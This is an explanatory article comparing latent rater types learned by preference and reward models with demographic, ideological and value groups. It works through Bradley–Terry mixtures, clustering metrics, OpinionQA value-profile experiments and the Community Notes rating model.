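# Do Latent Preference Types Learned from Ratings Match Demographic or Value Groups?

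## Latent preference types, group labels and how the two are compared

A latent preference type is a group of people, or a position on a scale, that a statistical model infers only from how people rate things. A group label is a recorded fact about a person, such as an age band, a country, a political party or a self-described ideology. A value group, which falls between the two, is a set of people who give similar answers to a questionnaire about their values or moral concerns. Political scientists, social media companies and AI developers sort people in these ways. The evidence differs from case to case on how often people who rate things alike also share an age, a nationality, a politics or a set of values.

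This question matters particularly to AI developers, who train chatbots on raters' preferences. They show raters (called "annotators" in much of the literature) pairs of chatbot responses and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a second model that gives preferred responses higher scores, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Developers usually use one reward model for all raters, so where raters disagree, the scores tend to follow the majority.

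Differences between people explain only some of the disagreement in ratings. Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus* and trace disagreement to the text, the task and the rater. An ambiguous sentence or a vague instruction can divide people who otherwise agree. One study in the survey found that raters contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Neither a type nor a label can predict these inconsistencies, so even a perfect sorting of raters would leave many ratings unexplained.

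### Ratings, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

Raters express preferences mainly through ratings and pairwise comparisons. A rating is a score for a single item, such as the toxicity of a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. A pairwise comparison is a choice between two items. Ratings reflect strength of feeling, but they also reflect response style, a habit of using the scale, such as leniency, that is unrelated to the item. Two people can rank ten responses in the same order while one gives mostly fours and the other mostly twos, and clustering their raw scores may well put them in different types. Comparisons remove leniency, but a single answer doesn't show whether the preference was slight or overwhelming.

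The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response a has a score r(a), and the probability that a rater prefers a to b depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1.39 gives 80%, and a deficit of 1.39 gives 20%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For chatbots, r is a neural network that takes the prompt and the response as input, so it can score responses that no one has compared.

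With a single function r, the model has to treat all disagreement as noise. Suppose half of a population prefers response X to response Y 80% of the time, and the other half prefers it 20% of the time. Overall, they choose X half the time, so the best single function gives X and Y the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *MiCRo* that when raters come from several subpopulations, any single Bradley–Terry model has a prediction error that a richer reward function cannot remove. Their lower bound on that error rises as the subpopulations' average preferences move apart.

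### Two ways to represent types

The direct repair is to give each type its own reward function. If there are K types and type k makes up a share π_k of the population, then

P(a over b) = Σ_k π_k σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b))

where the sum runs over the K types. Statisticians call this a mixture. Shen and colleagues let the shares vary with the prompt, so a type can matter a great deal for political questions and hardly at all for recipes. Their version attaches types to comparisons and does not need to know who made them. To sort people, a model also needs to know which comparisons came from the same person.

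*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) describes an algorithm that alternates between two steps. First, it computes the probability that each rater belongs to each type. It multiplies the type's share of the population by the probability that someone of that type would make all the choices the rater made, then rescales the results so that each rater's probabilities sum to one. Second, it refits each type's model, weighting each rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that type. For example, if two types are equally common and one chooses X 80% of the time while the other chooses it 20% of the time, a rater who picks X once has an 80% probability of belonging to the X-leaning type. A rater who makes the X-leaning choice on three such pairs in a row has a probability above 98%.

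Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that the types cannot be recovered if every rater supplies only one two-way comparison, however many raters there are. Their proof uses a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences of the other half. Every pair of responses then splits 50/50, just as it would if people chose at random. Asking each rater to pick a favourite out of three responses solves the problem under fairly mild conditions, and so does collecting a large and varied set of two-way comparisons from each person.

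They tested this on simulated raters with three personality types, two of which were mirror images of each other. Each rater gave one answer. When trained on two-way choices, the best-matching model for each mirror-image type predicted preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Training on three-way choices raised both figures to 58.4%. Training on the true personality labels gave 76.0% and 77.3%, so even with three-way choices the models missed most of the structure.

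A fixed number of types is in any case a simplification. Chidambaram and colleagues say that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, and they defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. The alternative is to give every rater a vector of weights over a small set of shared reward functions:

r_u(a) = w_u1 R_1(a) + w_u2 R_2(a) + … + w_uB R_B(a)

Here R_1 to R_B are the same for everyone, and only the weights w are specific to rater u. For example, R_1 might reward brevity and R_2 caution, although the fitted functions have no names. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn the shared functions and the weights together by minimising the logistic loss, which is the Bradley–Terry fit applied to each rater's own reward. For a new rater, whose ratings were not used in training, they freeze the shared functions and fit only the weights,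 which takes far fewer comparisons than fitting a whole reward model would.

Treating each rater as a blend of prototypes connects the two representations. In *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible responses, and a rater's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. Raters tend to prefer whichever response lies closer to their own ideal point. A rater with all the weight on one prototype is a pure type, but most raters can fall between prototypes.

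LoRe's weights are never negative and sum to one, so the model cannot represent a rater who dislikes what a shared function rewards unless another shared function rewards the opposite. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore allow negative weights. They also split each rater's weights into a population part and a personal deviation, and setting the deviations to zero shows how much the personal part contributes to prediction. With negative weights allowed, many different sets of shared functions produce exactly the same predictions, so the rewards implied for each rater are stable but the individual functions are not. A function R_3 that seems to track conservatism is therefore not "the conservatism dimension" of the data, because another equally good fit might spread conservatism over three functions.

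### Average differences, overlap and prediction

The question of whether types "match" groups can mean three different things, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

To test whether groups differ on average, a researcher compares the mean ratings of, for example, older and younger raters and checks whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. With enough raters, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the share of variance is more useful. This is the variation between the group averages divided by the total variation in the ratings. It is 0 when the group averages are identical and 1 when everyone within a group gives the same rating and only the groups differ.

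Researchers who cluster raters often use purity to measure how much preference types overlap with groups. The purity of a single cluster is the share of its members who carry its most common group label. For a whole clustering, purity is the share of all members who carry the most common label in their own cluster. In the worked example in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook chapter, three clusters hold 17 items in total, the most common class in each accounts for 5, 4 and 3 of them, and purity is 12/17, or 0.71.

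Purity can overstate how well clusters match group labels, for two reasons. It tends to rise with the number of clusters, reaching its maximum of 1 when every rater has their own cluster. It also cannot fall below the share of raters who have the most common label. If 70% of raters are American, any clustering, even a random one, has a purity of at least 0.70 for nationality.

Two other measures look at the whole pattern of overlap. The Rand index takes every possible pair of raters and counts how often the types and the groups agree about them, either by putting both people together or by keeping them apart. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about a person's group disappears once one knows their type. Both need a correction, because random clusters also agree with the groups to some extent. The standard form, which Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance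 Clustering Comparison Measures*, extend to a wider family of measures, is

adjusted score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

where the expected value comes from shuffling people at random while keeping the sizes of all the clusters and groups fixed. An adjusted score averages 0 for unrelated partitions and equals 1 for identical ones. Romano and colleagues recommend the adjusted Rand index when the reference groups are large and of equal size, and adjusted mutual information when they are uneven and some are small. Two sexes would be a case for the Rand index. Nationality, with a few big countries and a long tail of little ones, would call for mutual information.

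To test whether latent types or group labels better predict an individual's ratings, a researcher holds out some ratings from the fitting and tries to predict them. The simplest score is accuracy, which for comparisons is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the response with the higher predicted reward. Log loss is a stricter score that averages −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than an uncertain one. A model that always assigns 50% to each response has a log loss of 0.693.

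The difficulty of testing a latent type depends on whose ratings the researcher holds back. Predicting further ratings from people already in the training data is much easier than predicting those of a new rater, for whom the model has no data yet.

### A worked example

Suppose raters fall into two latent types of equal size. Raters of the first type prefer response X to response Y 80% of the time, and raters of the second type do so 20% of the time. The raters also fall into two groups of equal size, such as old and young. The first type includes 60% of the old raters and 40% of the young ones.

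The old then prefer X with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, and the young with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%. With 500 raters in each group, the standard error of the 12-point gap is about 3.1 points. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so a paper could truthfully report that age has a highly significant effect on the preference for X.

The same figures look very different when used to predict a rater's choice. Someone who knows only the rater's age does best to guess X for the old and Y for the young, and is right 56% of the time. Someone who knows the type is right 80% of the time. The gap is even wider in the share of variance explained. A yes/no choice that splits evenly has a variance of 0.25. The two age groups each lie 0.06 from the overall mean, so age explains 0.06² / 0.25, or about 1.4%, of the variance. The types each lie 0.30 from the mean, so type explains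 36%.

| | Group label | Latent type |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring X | 56% and 44% | 80% and 20% |
| Share of variance explained | 1.4% | 36% |
| Accuracy for individuals | 56% | 80% |
| Log loss (0.693 for a coin toss) | 0.686 | 0.500 |

Each type draws 60% of its members from one age group, so the purity of the overlap is 0.60, where the lowest possible value is 0.50. The uncorrected Rand index is 0.52. The adjusted Rand index is 0.04 and adjusted mutual information is 0.03, both close to what a random assignment would give. So the age groups differ on average, but the types hardly match them, and type is a far better predictor than age group.

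Labels are not necessarily poor predictors. If 90% of the old and 10% of the young belonged to the X-leaning type, age would predict individual choices with 74% accuracy and explain 23% of the variance, and the adjusted Rand index would be 0.64. In this setup, the label predicts choices only through its association with the type, so the strength of that association limits its accuracy. Real labels may also carry information that a fitted type misses. This can be tested by adding the label to a model that already uses the rater's own ratings and checking whether the predictions improve.

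The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individual members of a group from the group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, give the example that white raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this may not be true of every white rater. In the age example, someone who takes "the old prefer X" to describe each old rater mispredicts 44% of their choices. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can help predict individuals when used as base rates, which are starting estimates to revise with evidence about the person.

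### The unequal cost of types and labels

Comparing 80% with 56% is unfair in one respect, because the label is available before a person has rated anything, while the type can be inferred only from their ratings. For a new rater, the type model can only use the population average, which gives 50% accuracy in the example, so the label predicts better at 56%.

The advantage does not last long if other pairs of responses divide the two types just as sharply and a rater's choices are independent once the type is fixed. After one observed comparison, the best prediction of the next is right 68% of the time with or without the age label, because a 60/40 starting estimate is too weak to overturn a choice that favours one type by 80 to 20. The label only makes the predicted probabilities slightly better, lowering log loss from 0.627 to 0.623. Accuracy rises to about 74% after three comparisons and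 about 77% after five, approaching the ceiling of 80%.

Real choices show a similar but less clear pattern. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used seven surveys and travel diaries in which people chose between modes of transport, cars, beers or credit cards, rather than rating text. One of its models learns from other people's choices and can start from either the population average or an estimate that also uses a person's recorded traits. Before a person's first choice, using traits raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.3% for trips in London and from 46.1% to 54.0% for beer, with 100 test users per dataset. On the other five datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.8.

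The two exceptions are less surprising because their data include traits that are much closer to a past choice than age or income is. The London records include whether a traveller holds a driving licence and whether the household owns a car, and the beer survey asked people what kind of beer they usually drink.

Arcanjo and colleagues also built a starting estimate by asking a language model to guess each person's trade-offs from their traits. On three datasets, including London and beer, this start was more accurate than an uninformed one at first, but the advantage disappeared after one observed choice. On three others, the advantage was still 2 to 4 points at the last step that all users reached.

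Researchers can estimate a new rater's type from fewer ratings by choosing carefully which responses the rater compares. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) selects pairs of responses according to how uncertain the model is about the rater, and re-estimates the rater's weights on the shared reward functions after each round. Those functions are already known, so the estimation is an ordinary logistic regression. This approach assumes that raters differ in stable ways. Eldagla and colleagues gave their model between 5 and 50 comparisons from each new rater in a set of chatbot preferences, and it never predicted better than the population average alone.

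Group labels also have drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. Someone has to ask raters for them, and raters may decline to answer or fit none of the categories. Xu and Jurgens list intrusion on privacy and misrepresentation of identity among the risks. A questionnaire about values takes longer to answer than a question about age, but raters can answer both before they rate anything. A value group can therefore be useful for a new rater, whereas a latent type can't be inferred until the rater has given some ratings.

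## Political opinion surveys: clusters that recover left and right

Latent types match a group label most closely in political opinion surveys. The items in these surveys are political statements, so a rater who agrees that the government should do more for the poor is also declaring a value. A cluster of people with similar answers is therefore both a latent type and a value group. Self-described ideology, which is the rater's own summary of much the same opinions, is the label that fits these clusters best.

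Pollsters sorted people in this way long before AI developers did. Pew Research Center (2026), a US research organisation, surveyed 10,357 adults in November 2025 and used cluster analysis to divide them into nine groups, in the ninth version of a typology it began nearly 40 years ago. A person's group depends on their answers to 30 questions about social and political values (Pew Research Center, *Appendix B*). *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Gracia, 2026) notes that party membership plays no part in the sorting. Some groups are nonetheless highly partisan, while others mix views from left and right. Pew also found that the share of people in each group varies considerably by age, race and ethnicity.

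Pew's surveys have become a standard test for AI models that predict people's opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 of these surveys into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions, to compare the opinions that language models express with those of 60 groups of Americans. The dataset also records each person's answers, party, ideology, religion, race, income and other attributes, so researchers can use it to compare latent types with group labels.

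### Turning answers into a value profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, describe raters in words instead of numbers. They use two language models. The first, an encoder, takes some of a rater's answers and writes a value profile, a short text describing the values that would explain those answers. They prompt it to list general beliefs and allow it to speculate. One profile describes a person who is "skeptical of government efficiency", leans conservative and thinks military strength is important for peace. The second model, a decoder, uses the profile to give a probability for each possible answer to a new question.

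Sorensen and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as their main encoder, without training it further. They trained only the decoder, Gemma 2, a smaller Google model. They randomly divided each rater's answers between those the encoder received as input and those the decoder had to predict. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, repeating this for five random splits. The decoder was therefore tested on raters it had not been trained on, although the encoder received some of their answers.

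The value of a profile is the amount by which it reduces the decoder's log loss on the held-out answers:

usable information = (loss with no information about the rater) − (loss with the profile)

The same formula works for any other information about a rater, such as their party or a sample of their answers. Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each kind of information so that each could learn to use its input well. On OpinionQA, the loss was 0.987 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with no information about the rater and 0.829 with up to 32 of the rater's own answers, a gain of 0.158 nats. This means the typical probability the decoder gave to a rater's actual answer rose from about 37% to 44%.

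A profile could help the decoder for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same question and asked Gemini which profile went with which prediction. Gemini was right 94.8% of the time on OpinionQA, where guessing would give 50%. The test was somewhat easy, since they picked the profiles that differed most and the judge came from the same model family as the encoder. Still, the result suggests that the decoder responds to what the profiles mean.

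### The clustering algorithm

A separate profile for every rater is not yet a set of types. To find types, Sorensen and colleagues looked for a handful of profiles that could stand in for everyone's:

1. Draw 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
2. Have the decoder predict the answers to every question under every candidate. With 77 questions, that makes 7,700 predictions.
3. For each rater i and candidate profile v, add up the log loss on the answers set aside for fitting: L(i, v) = Σ_j −ln P(y_ij | question j, profile v), where y_ij is the rater's answer to question j.
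4. Choose the set C of K profiles that minimises Σ_i min_{v in C} L(i, v), the total loss when each rater goes to the profile in C that predicts them best.

For instance, if one cluster's profile gives probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% to a rater's three answers, the rater's loss under it is 0.36 + 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.56. If a second cluster's profile gives 30%, 40% and 50%, the loss is 2.81, so the rater joins the first cluster.

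Trying every set in step 4 is impractical because there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100. Instead, the algorithm starts from an initial set and goes through its profiles one at a time, replacing each with the candidate that lowers the total loss most while the others stay fixed. It stops when no replacement lowers the loss. This usually finds a good set but doesn't guarantee the best one.

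Sorensen and colleagues then trained a new decoder that was given only each rater's cluster, and placed every test rater in the cluster whose profile best predicted the answers used for fitting. Unlike many clustering methods, this one doesn't need raters to have rated the same items, because the decoder can predict answers to any item from any profile.

### Results on the political survey

The OpinionQA data in this experiment contain 731,000 answers from about 10,000 raters. The results below are for test raters.

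| What the decoder knew about the rater | Usable information (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 52.0% |
| Race | 0.004 | 52.5% |
| Religion | 0.022 | 53.7% |
| Party | 0.069 | 57.1% |
| Self-described ideology | 0.091 | 59.2% |
| All 11 recorded attributes | 0.128 | 61.0% |
| Which of 2 clusters | 0.088 | 59.3% |
| Which of 4 clusters | 0.109 | 60.1% |
| Which of 8 clusters | 0.121 | 60.8% |
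| The rater's own value profile | 0.117 | 60.3% |
| Up to 32 of the rater's answers | 0.158 | 62.3% |
| All 11 attributes and the value profile | 0.158 | 62.4% |

Two clusters preserve more than half of the usable information in the raters' own answers. Sorensen and colleagues report 51% in their main text and 56% in their detailed results, and the table implies 56%. Two clusters are about as informative as the full five-step ideology scale, which runs from very conservative to very liberal. Four clusters are clearly more informative. Eight are as informative as an individual profile for each rater, so the profiles seem to add little beyond a few broad political types.

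The two clusters are also recognisably left and right. One consists almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and most members of the other call themselves liberal. Neither the encoder nor the decoder received anyone's stated ideology during this process.

This result is less surprising because the encoder could infer ideology from the answers and include it in the profiles. Several of the published sample profiles use the word "conservative", and one cluster description includes the phrase "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade". A model trained on a large amount of text has already learned which American opinions tend to go together. But the algorithm could have selected any of the 100 candidates, and it selected profiles that divide people by ideology because those predicted the answers best.

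The overlap also shows up in the predictions. If the attributes and the profiles carried unrelated information, the decoder would gain roughly 0.128 + 0.117 = 0.245 nats from having both, but it gained 0.158. The two therefore share about 0.087 nats, or about three quarters of what the profiles provide. This estimate is rough because each figure comes from a separately trained decoder.

Ideology accounts for most of this match, and ordinary demographic attributes account for very little. Region, citizenship, sex, education, income, marital status and race each gave between 0 and 0.004 nats. The 11 attributes don't include age, so the experiment doesn't show whether the clusters differ by age.

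### How far the result goes

Sorensen and colleagues conclude that their clusters explain raters' differences better than the most predictive demographic grouping. This is true of single attributes, but the decoder gained more from all 11 attributes together (0.128 nats) than from eight clusters. The attributes are much more detailed, since their answer options allow more than 20 million combinations. But the raters have already supplied them, so a developer who has these records would do slightly better using them all than replacing them with a cluster.

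The algorithm used on average about half of a new rater's survey answers to place them in a cluster, whereas the ideology label takes one answer. In the same experiment, four of a rater's other answers gave the decoder 0.081 nats and eight gave 0.117, so the ideology question gave as much information as somewhere between four and eight ordinary questions.

The choice of survey also makes a match with ideology more likely. Sorensen and colleagues call their data Wave 27, but Santurkar and colleagues list Wave 27 as a 2017 survey about automation, with 96 questions and 4,135 participants. The 77 questions and roughly 10,000 raters in Sorensen and colleagues' data better fit Wave 92, a survey of political views from July 2021 with 10,221 participants. Pew Research Center built its 2021 typology from a survey with the same dates and number of participants, so the questions were probably very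 good at dividing Americans by political values, and few AI developers collect ratings like that.

### The same method on other kinds of ratings

Sorensen and colleagues ran the experiment on five more datasets. One contains judgements of whether online comments are hateful, and another, DICES, contains ratings of how safe chatbot conversations are. PRISM records which chatbot responses people prefer. A fourth records the political opinions of people in the UK on a seven-point scale. In ValuePrism, the "raters" are written values, rights and duties rather than people, and each one supports or opposes various actions.

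| Dataset | Recorded attributes | Value profile | Both | Rater's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Hateful comments | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.079 |
| DICES | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.105 |
| UK opinions | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| PRISM | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| ValuePrism | none | 0.286 | none | 0.305 |

All figures are usable information in nats. Profiles provide more usable information than recorded attributes on every dataset that includes such attributes, except OpinionQA. The difference is large for hateful comments and chatbot safety, where the attributes provided almost none. It is less certain for UK opinions and PRISM, which have fewer than 10,000 ratings each. The UK difference of 0.006 nats is within the margin of error.

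In Sorensen and colleagues' figures, attributes and profiles together do best only on the two opinion surveys, though the paper says the combination generally does best. On the other three datasets, adding the attributes to the profile made no difference or slightly raised the loss. So adding a rater's attributes to a profile of their values seems to help mainly when the ratings are political opinions.

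The profiles also depend on the quality of the encoder. When the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 wrote the OpinionQA profiles, they gave only 0.069 nats, as much as party alone. The 27-billion-parameter version matched Gemini on OpinionQA, but on DICES, predictions were worse with profiles from either Gemma model than with no profile.

Clusters were less successful outside the American survey. Eight clusters kept 46% of the usable information for hateful comments and 23% for ValuePrism, whose thousands of distinct values are hard to reduce to a few types. For hateful comments, four clusters gave 0.029 nats, compared with 0.010 for the best single attribute, how important religion is to the rater. On the UK survey, clusters gave no gain, although the questions were political. That dataset has only 259 raters and about 3,100 ratings, so the decoder may have had too little data. Clusters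 were very informative on DICES but did not match any of the recorded groups, and on PRISM the results are too noisy to rank them.

Sorensen and colleagues infer from the contrast between OpinionQA and DICES that clusters resemble demographic groups where those groups are predictive. This is plausible, since an algorithm that minimises prediction error should find a division that strongly affects the answers. However, two datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

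### Types from the answers alone

Sorensen and colleagues' encoder already contains information about politics. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, used a simpler method without that information. They applied collaborative filtering, a technique common in film and shopping recommendations, to all 15 surveys in OpinionQA. Their version of the data has 18,339 people and 1,476 questions.

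They first converted each answer to a number from 0 for the first option on the scale to 1 for the last. They then gave each rater i a vector u_i and each question j a vector q_j, both of 16 numbers, and chose the vectors to minimise

Σ (u_i · q_j − r_ij)²

where r_ij is the rater's answer and the sum covers only questions that the rater answered. The model knows nothing about the wording of the questions. Two raters get similar vectors if their answers follow similar patterns, even if they took different surveys that are linked only through other people. Finally, Li and colleagues grouped nearby vectors with K-means, a standard clustering method, and settled on six clusters because further ones improved the fit only a little.

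Party differences reappeared, with two of the six clusters leaning Republican and four leaning Democratic. The Democratic-leaning clusters also differ in education and race. Two consist mostly of people with postgraduate education and two mostly of people with a high-school education, and one of the high-school clusters is mostly Black and Hispanic. Every cluster still contains a mixture of groups. With more topics and more than two clusters, the types follow a combination of party, education and race but don't match any of them exactly.

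One of the Republican-leaning clusters is hard to interpret as a political position. Almost all its members make allowing more legal immigrants a top priority, and almost all think that cutting illegal immigration would do a great deal to reduce economic inequality. They say being a gun owner is very important to their identity, and nearly all think it would be a very good thing if racial minorities became the majority. Li and colleagues describe this cluster's answers to nine questions, and the most common answer to each is at the top of the scale. This looks more like a response style than an ideology. It could also be an artefact of the method, because the model predicts the first option for anyone whose vector is close to zero.

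Li and colleagues then tested how well the types predict individual answers. They trained a small network to turn a rater's vector into a prefix that steers a language model, then replaced the rater's own vector with the average for a cluster or a group and compared the results. With GPT-J, the most accurate of the four language models they tried, accuracy was 55.8% using the six clusters and 55.6% using six party groups. On the other models, the clusters led by 0.1 to 1.4 points. As on Sorensen and colleagues' data, a few clusters do about as well as the best political label.

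This experiment also divided people by both religion and party, which makes 96 groups and gave 56.5% with GPT-J. These groups did better than the six clusters with GPT-J and the other three models, although Li and colleagues write that clusters outperform combinations of attributes. Ten clusters learned from answers predicted better than the 96 groups, at 57.1%, and fifty clusters gave 59.9%. The rater's own vector gave 61.8%, so even fifty clusters lost some of what distinguished individuals.

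The model needs many answers from a new rater before that rater's vector is useful. GPT-J's accuracy was 41.4% after one answer, 52.2% after ten and 55.1% after twenty, which is still slightly below the accuracy from using party for raters seen in training. After 100 answers it was 58.8%. Li and colleagues report improvements of 57% to 77% over their best baselines, but those baselines were prompted language models with no training on the survey. The comparison with party averages is more informative about types and labels because it used the same trained network.

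### Like-minded people with different labels

An earlier result seems to contradict these findings. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) concluded in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* that opinions, demographics and ideology "are not mutual predictors". They compared pairs of people in OpinionQA who had answered more than ten of the same questions, and counted a pair as like-minded if at least 70% of their answers matched. On most topics, about 80% of like-minded pairs had different ideologies.

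For comparison, only about 16% of all pairs share an ideology, so 84% of like-minded pairs would differ even if ideology had nothing to do with opinions. In the survey of political views, 40% of like-minded pairs share an ideology, well over twice the rate for all pairs. The share is 33% for global attitudes, but only 19% for guns and 18% for automation, barely above the rate for all pairs.

Clusters could separate left from right even though 60% of like-minded pairs in the political survey have different political labels. Suppose there are six labels of equal size, three on the left and three on the right, and that only a person's side affects their opinions. Two people picked at random would share a label 17% of the time. Like-minded pairs would come almost entirely from the same side, so they would share a label about 33% of the time. Two clusters could then separate left and right perfectly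 while about 67% of like-minded pairs had different labels. Hwang and colleagues took both party and self-described ideology into account, so they probably counted many pairs from the same side as different.

Hwang and colleagues also compared people who matched on every recorded demographic attribute. Agreement between them, measured with Cohen's kappa, was around 0.4 to 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People with identical recorded demographics therefore often disagree. This doesn't show how much demographics matter, because Hwang and colleagues give no corresponding figure for people with different demographics.

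Their prediction experiment is easier to compare with the later work. In 2023 they prompted an OpenAI model, without further training, to answer survey questions as specific people would, using 100 people for each of 15 topics. Overall accuracy was 43% with no information about the person and 47% with demographics and ideology. The person's eight most relevant past answers were more useful, giving 52% alone and 54% when combined with demographics and ideology.

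The political survey was an exception, because past answers added little to the labels. The labels raised accuracy from 41% to 51%, and adding past answers raised it only to 52%. Past answers added 12 points beyond the labels on guns and 13 on views about gender. Two years later, Sorensen and colleagues' trained decoder was more accurate but showed a similarly small gain on what appears to be the same political survey. It scored 61.0% with the recorded attributes and 62.4% when a value profile was added.

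## Community Notes: a rater dimension that follows national politics

Opinion surveys ask people about politics directly, so their answers unsurprisingly sort them into left and right. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), instead asks volunteers to rate short notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Other volunteers write the notes, which correct posts or add context to them. X uses these ratings alone to place every rater on a scale, and it uses the raters' positions to decide which notes the public sees.

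Twitter began testing Community Notes in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, a threshold that a coordinated group could meet on its own. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that replaced it, which favours notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree.

### The model

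For rater u and note n, the model predicts

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater's leniency i_u accounts for response style. The note quality i_n is how helpful people find the note once the model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint.

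The last term represents viewpoint. Each rater has a factor f_u and each note has a factor f_n, both single numbers that can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating if the signs match and lowers it if they differ. The rater factor is the latent type here.

Fitting the model means choosing all these numbers to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

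Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (intercepts)² + 0.03 × (factors)²

The penalty adds up the squares of the intercepts (μ, i_u and i_n) and the factors, with the intercepts weighted five times as heavily. When quality and viewpoint could explain a set of ratings equally well, explaining them by viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty. Wojcik and colleagues chose this weighting because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. In their version, a note with a quality of at least 0.40 counts as helpful, one at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and the rest need more ratings.

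Suppose that μ is 0.5, that no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and that ratings of other notes have already placed raters in two camps, with factors of +1 and −1. Three new notes each receive ten ratings:

| Ratings received | Quality i_n | Factor f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "helpful", 5 from each camp | 0.49 | 0 | Helpful |
| 10 "helpful", all from the +1 camp | 0.08 | 0.42 | Needs more ratings |
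| 5 "helpful" from the +1 camp, 5 "not helpful" from the −1 camp | 0 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |

The first two notes have the same ten ratings, but only the first passes. Everyone rated the second note 0.5 above the mean, and any values of i_n and f_n with the same total fit those ratings equally well. The penalty is smallest when f_n is five times i_n, so i_n, the quality term, is only a sixth of the total. With equal penalties, i_n would be half the total, or 0.25, which is still too low for the note to pass.

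Helpful ratings from the other camp change this, because with a high f_n the model would wrongly predict that those raters dislike the note. If one of the second note's ten raters came from the −1 camp and rated it helpful, its quality would rise to 0.48. A single rater has less influence in practice, because the live system has further checks, such as a minimum number of helpful ratings.

### The evidence linking the factor to ideology

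The model has no political inputs, so linking its factor to politics requires outside data. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not in the programme. Both Democrats and Republicans found notes chosen by this kind of model more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively. This result would be expected if the factor captured party differences, but the evidence is indirect because the survey measured the politics of readers, not of the raters whose factors the model had estimated.

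The largest test so far is by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They started with all 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025. After dropping notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10, they refitted the model on 1.45 million notes and about 821,000 raters.

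X publishes raters' records under pseudonyms and does not link them to accounts, so the researchers could not compare rater factors with raters' own politics. Instead, they compared each note's factor with the politics of the person who wrote the post it was attached to. Raters on the left tend to find notes helpful when they correct posts from the right, and vice versa. If the factor is political, notes on left-wing posts and notes on right-wing posts should have factors with opposite signs.

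Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated the politics of people who post from which members of parliament those people follow. A statistical method placed accounts close together if they followed the same politicians. Its first dimension was the division that best explained who followed whom. The researchers also used an expert survey of political parties to place each account on a left–right scale and on an anti-elite scale, which measures criticism of elites and institutions. Thirteen countries had at least 1,000 suitable accounts with notes on their posts, from 1,275 in Mexico to 14,582 in the United States.

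Their measure of agreement is the AUC, or area under the curve. Take one account whose notes mostly have positive factors and another whose notes mostly have negative ones. The AUC is the probability that the account's political position puts the two in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the main division in each country, it averaged about 0.81. These are seven of the thirteen countries:

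| Country | Main division | Left–right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 |
| Spain | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.787 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 |
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 |
| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 |

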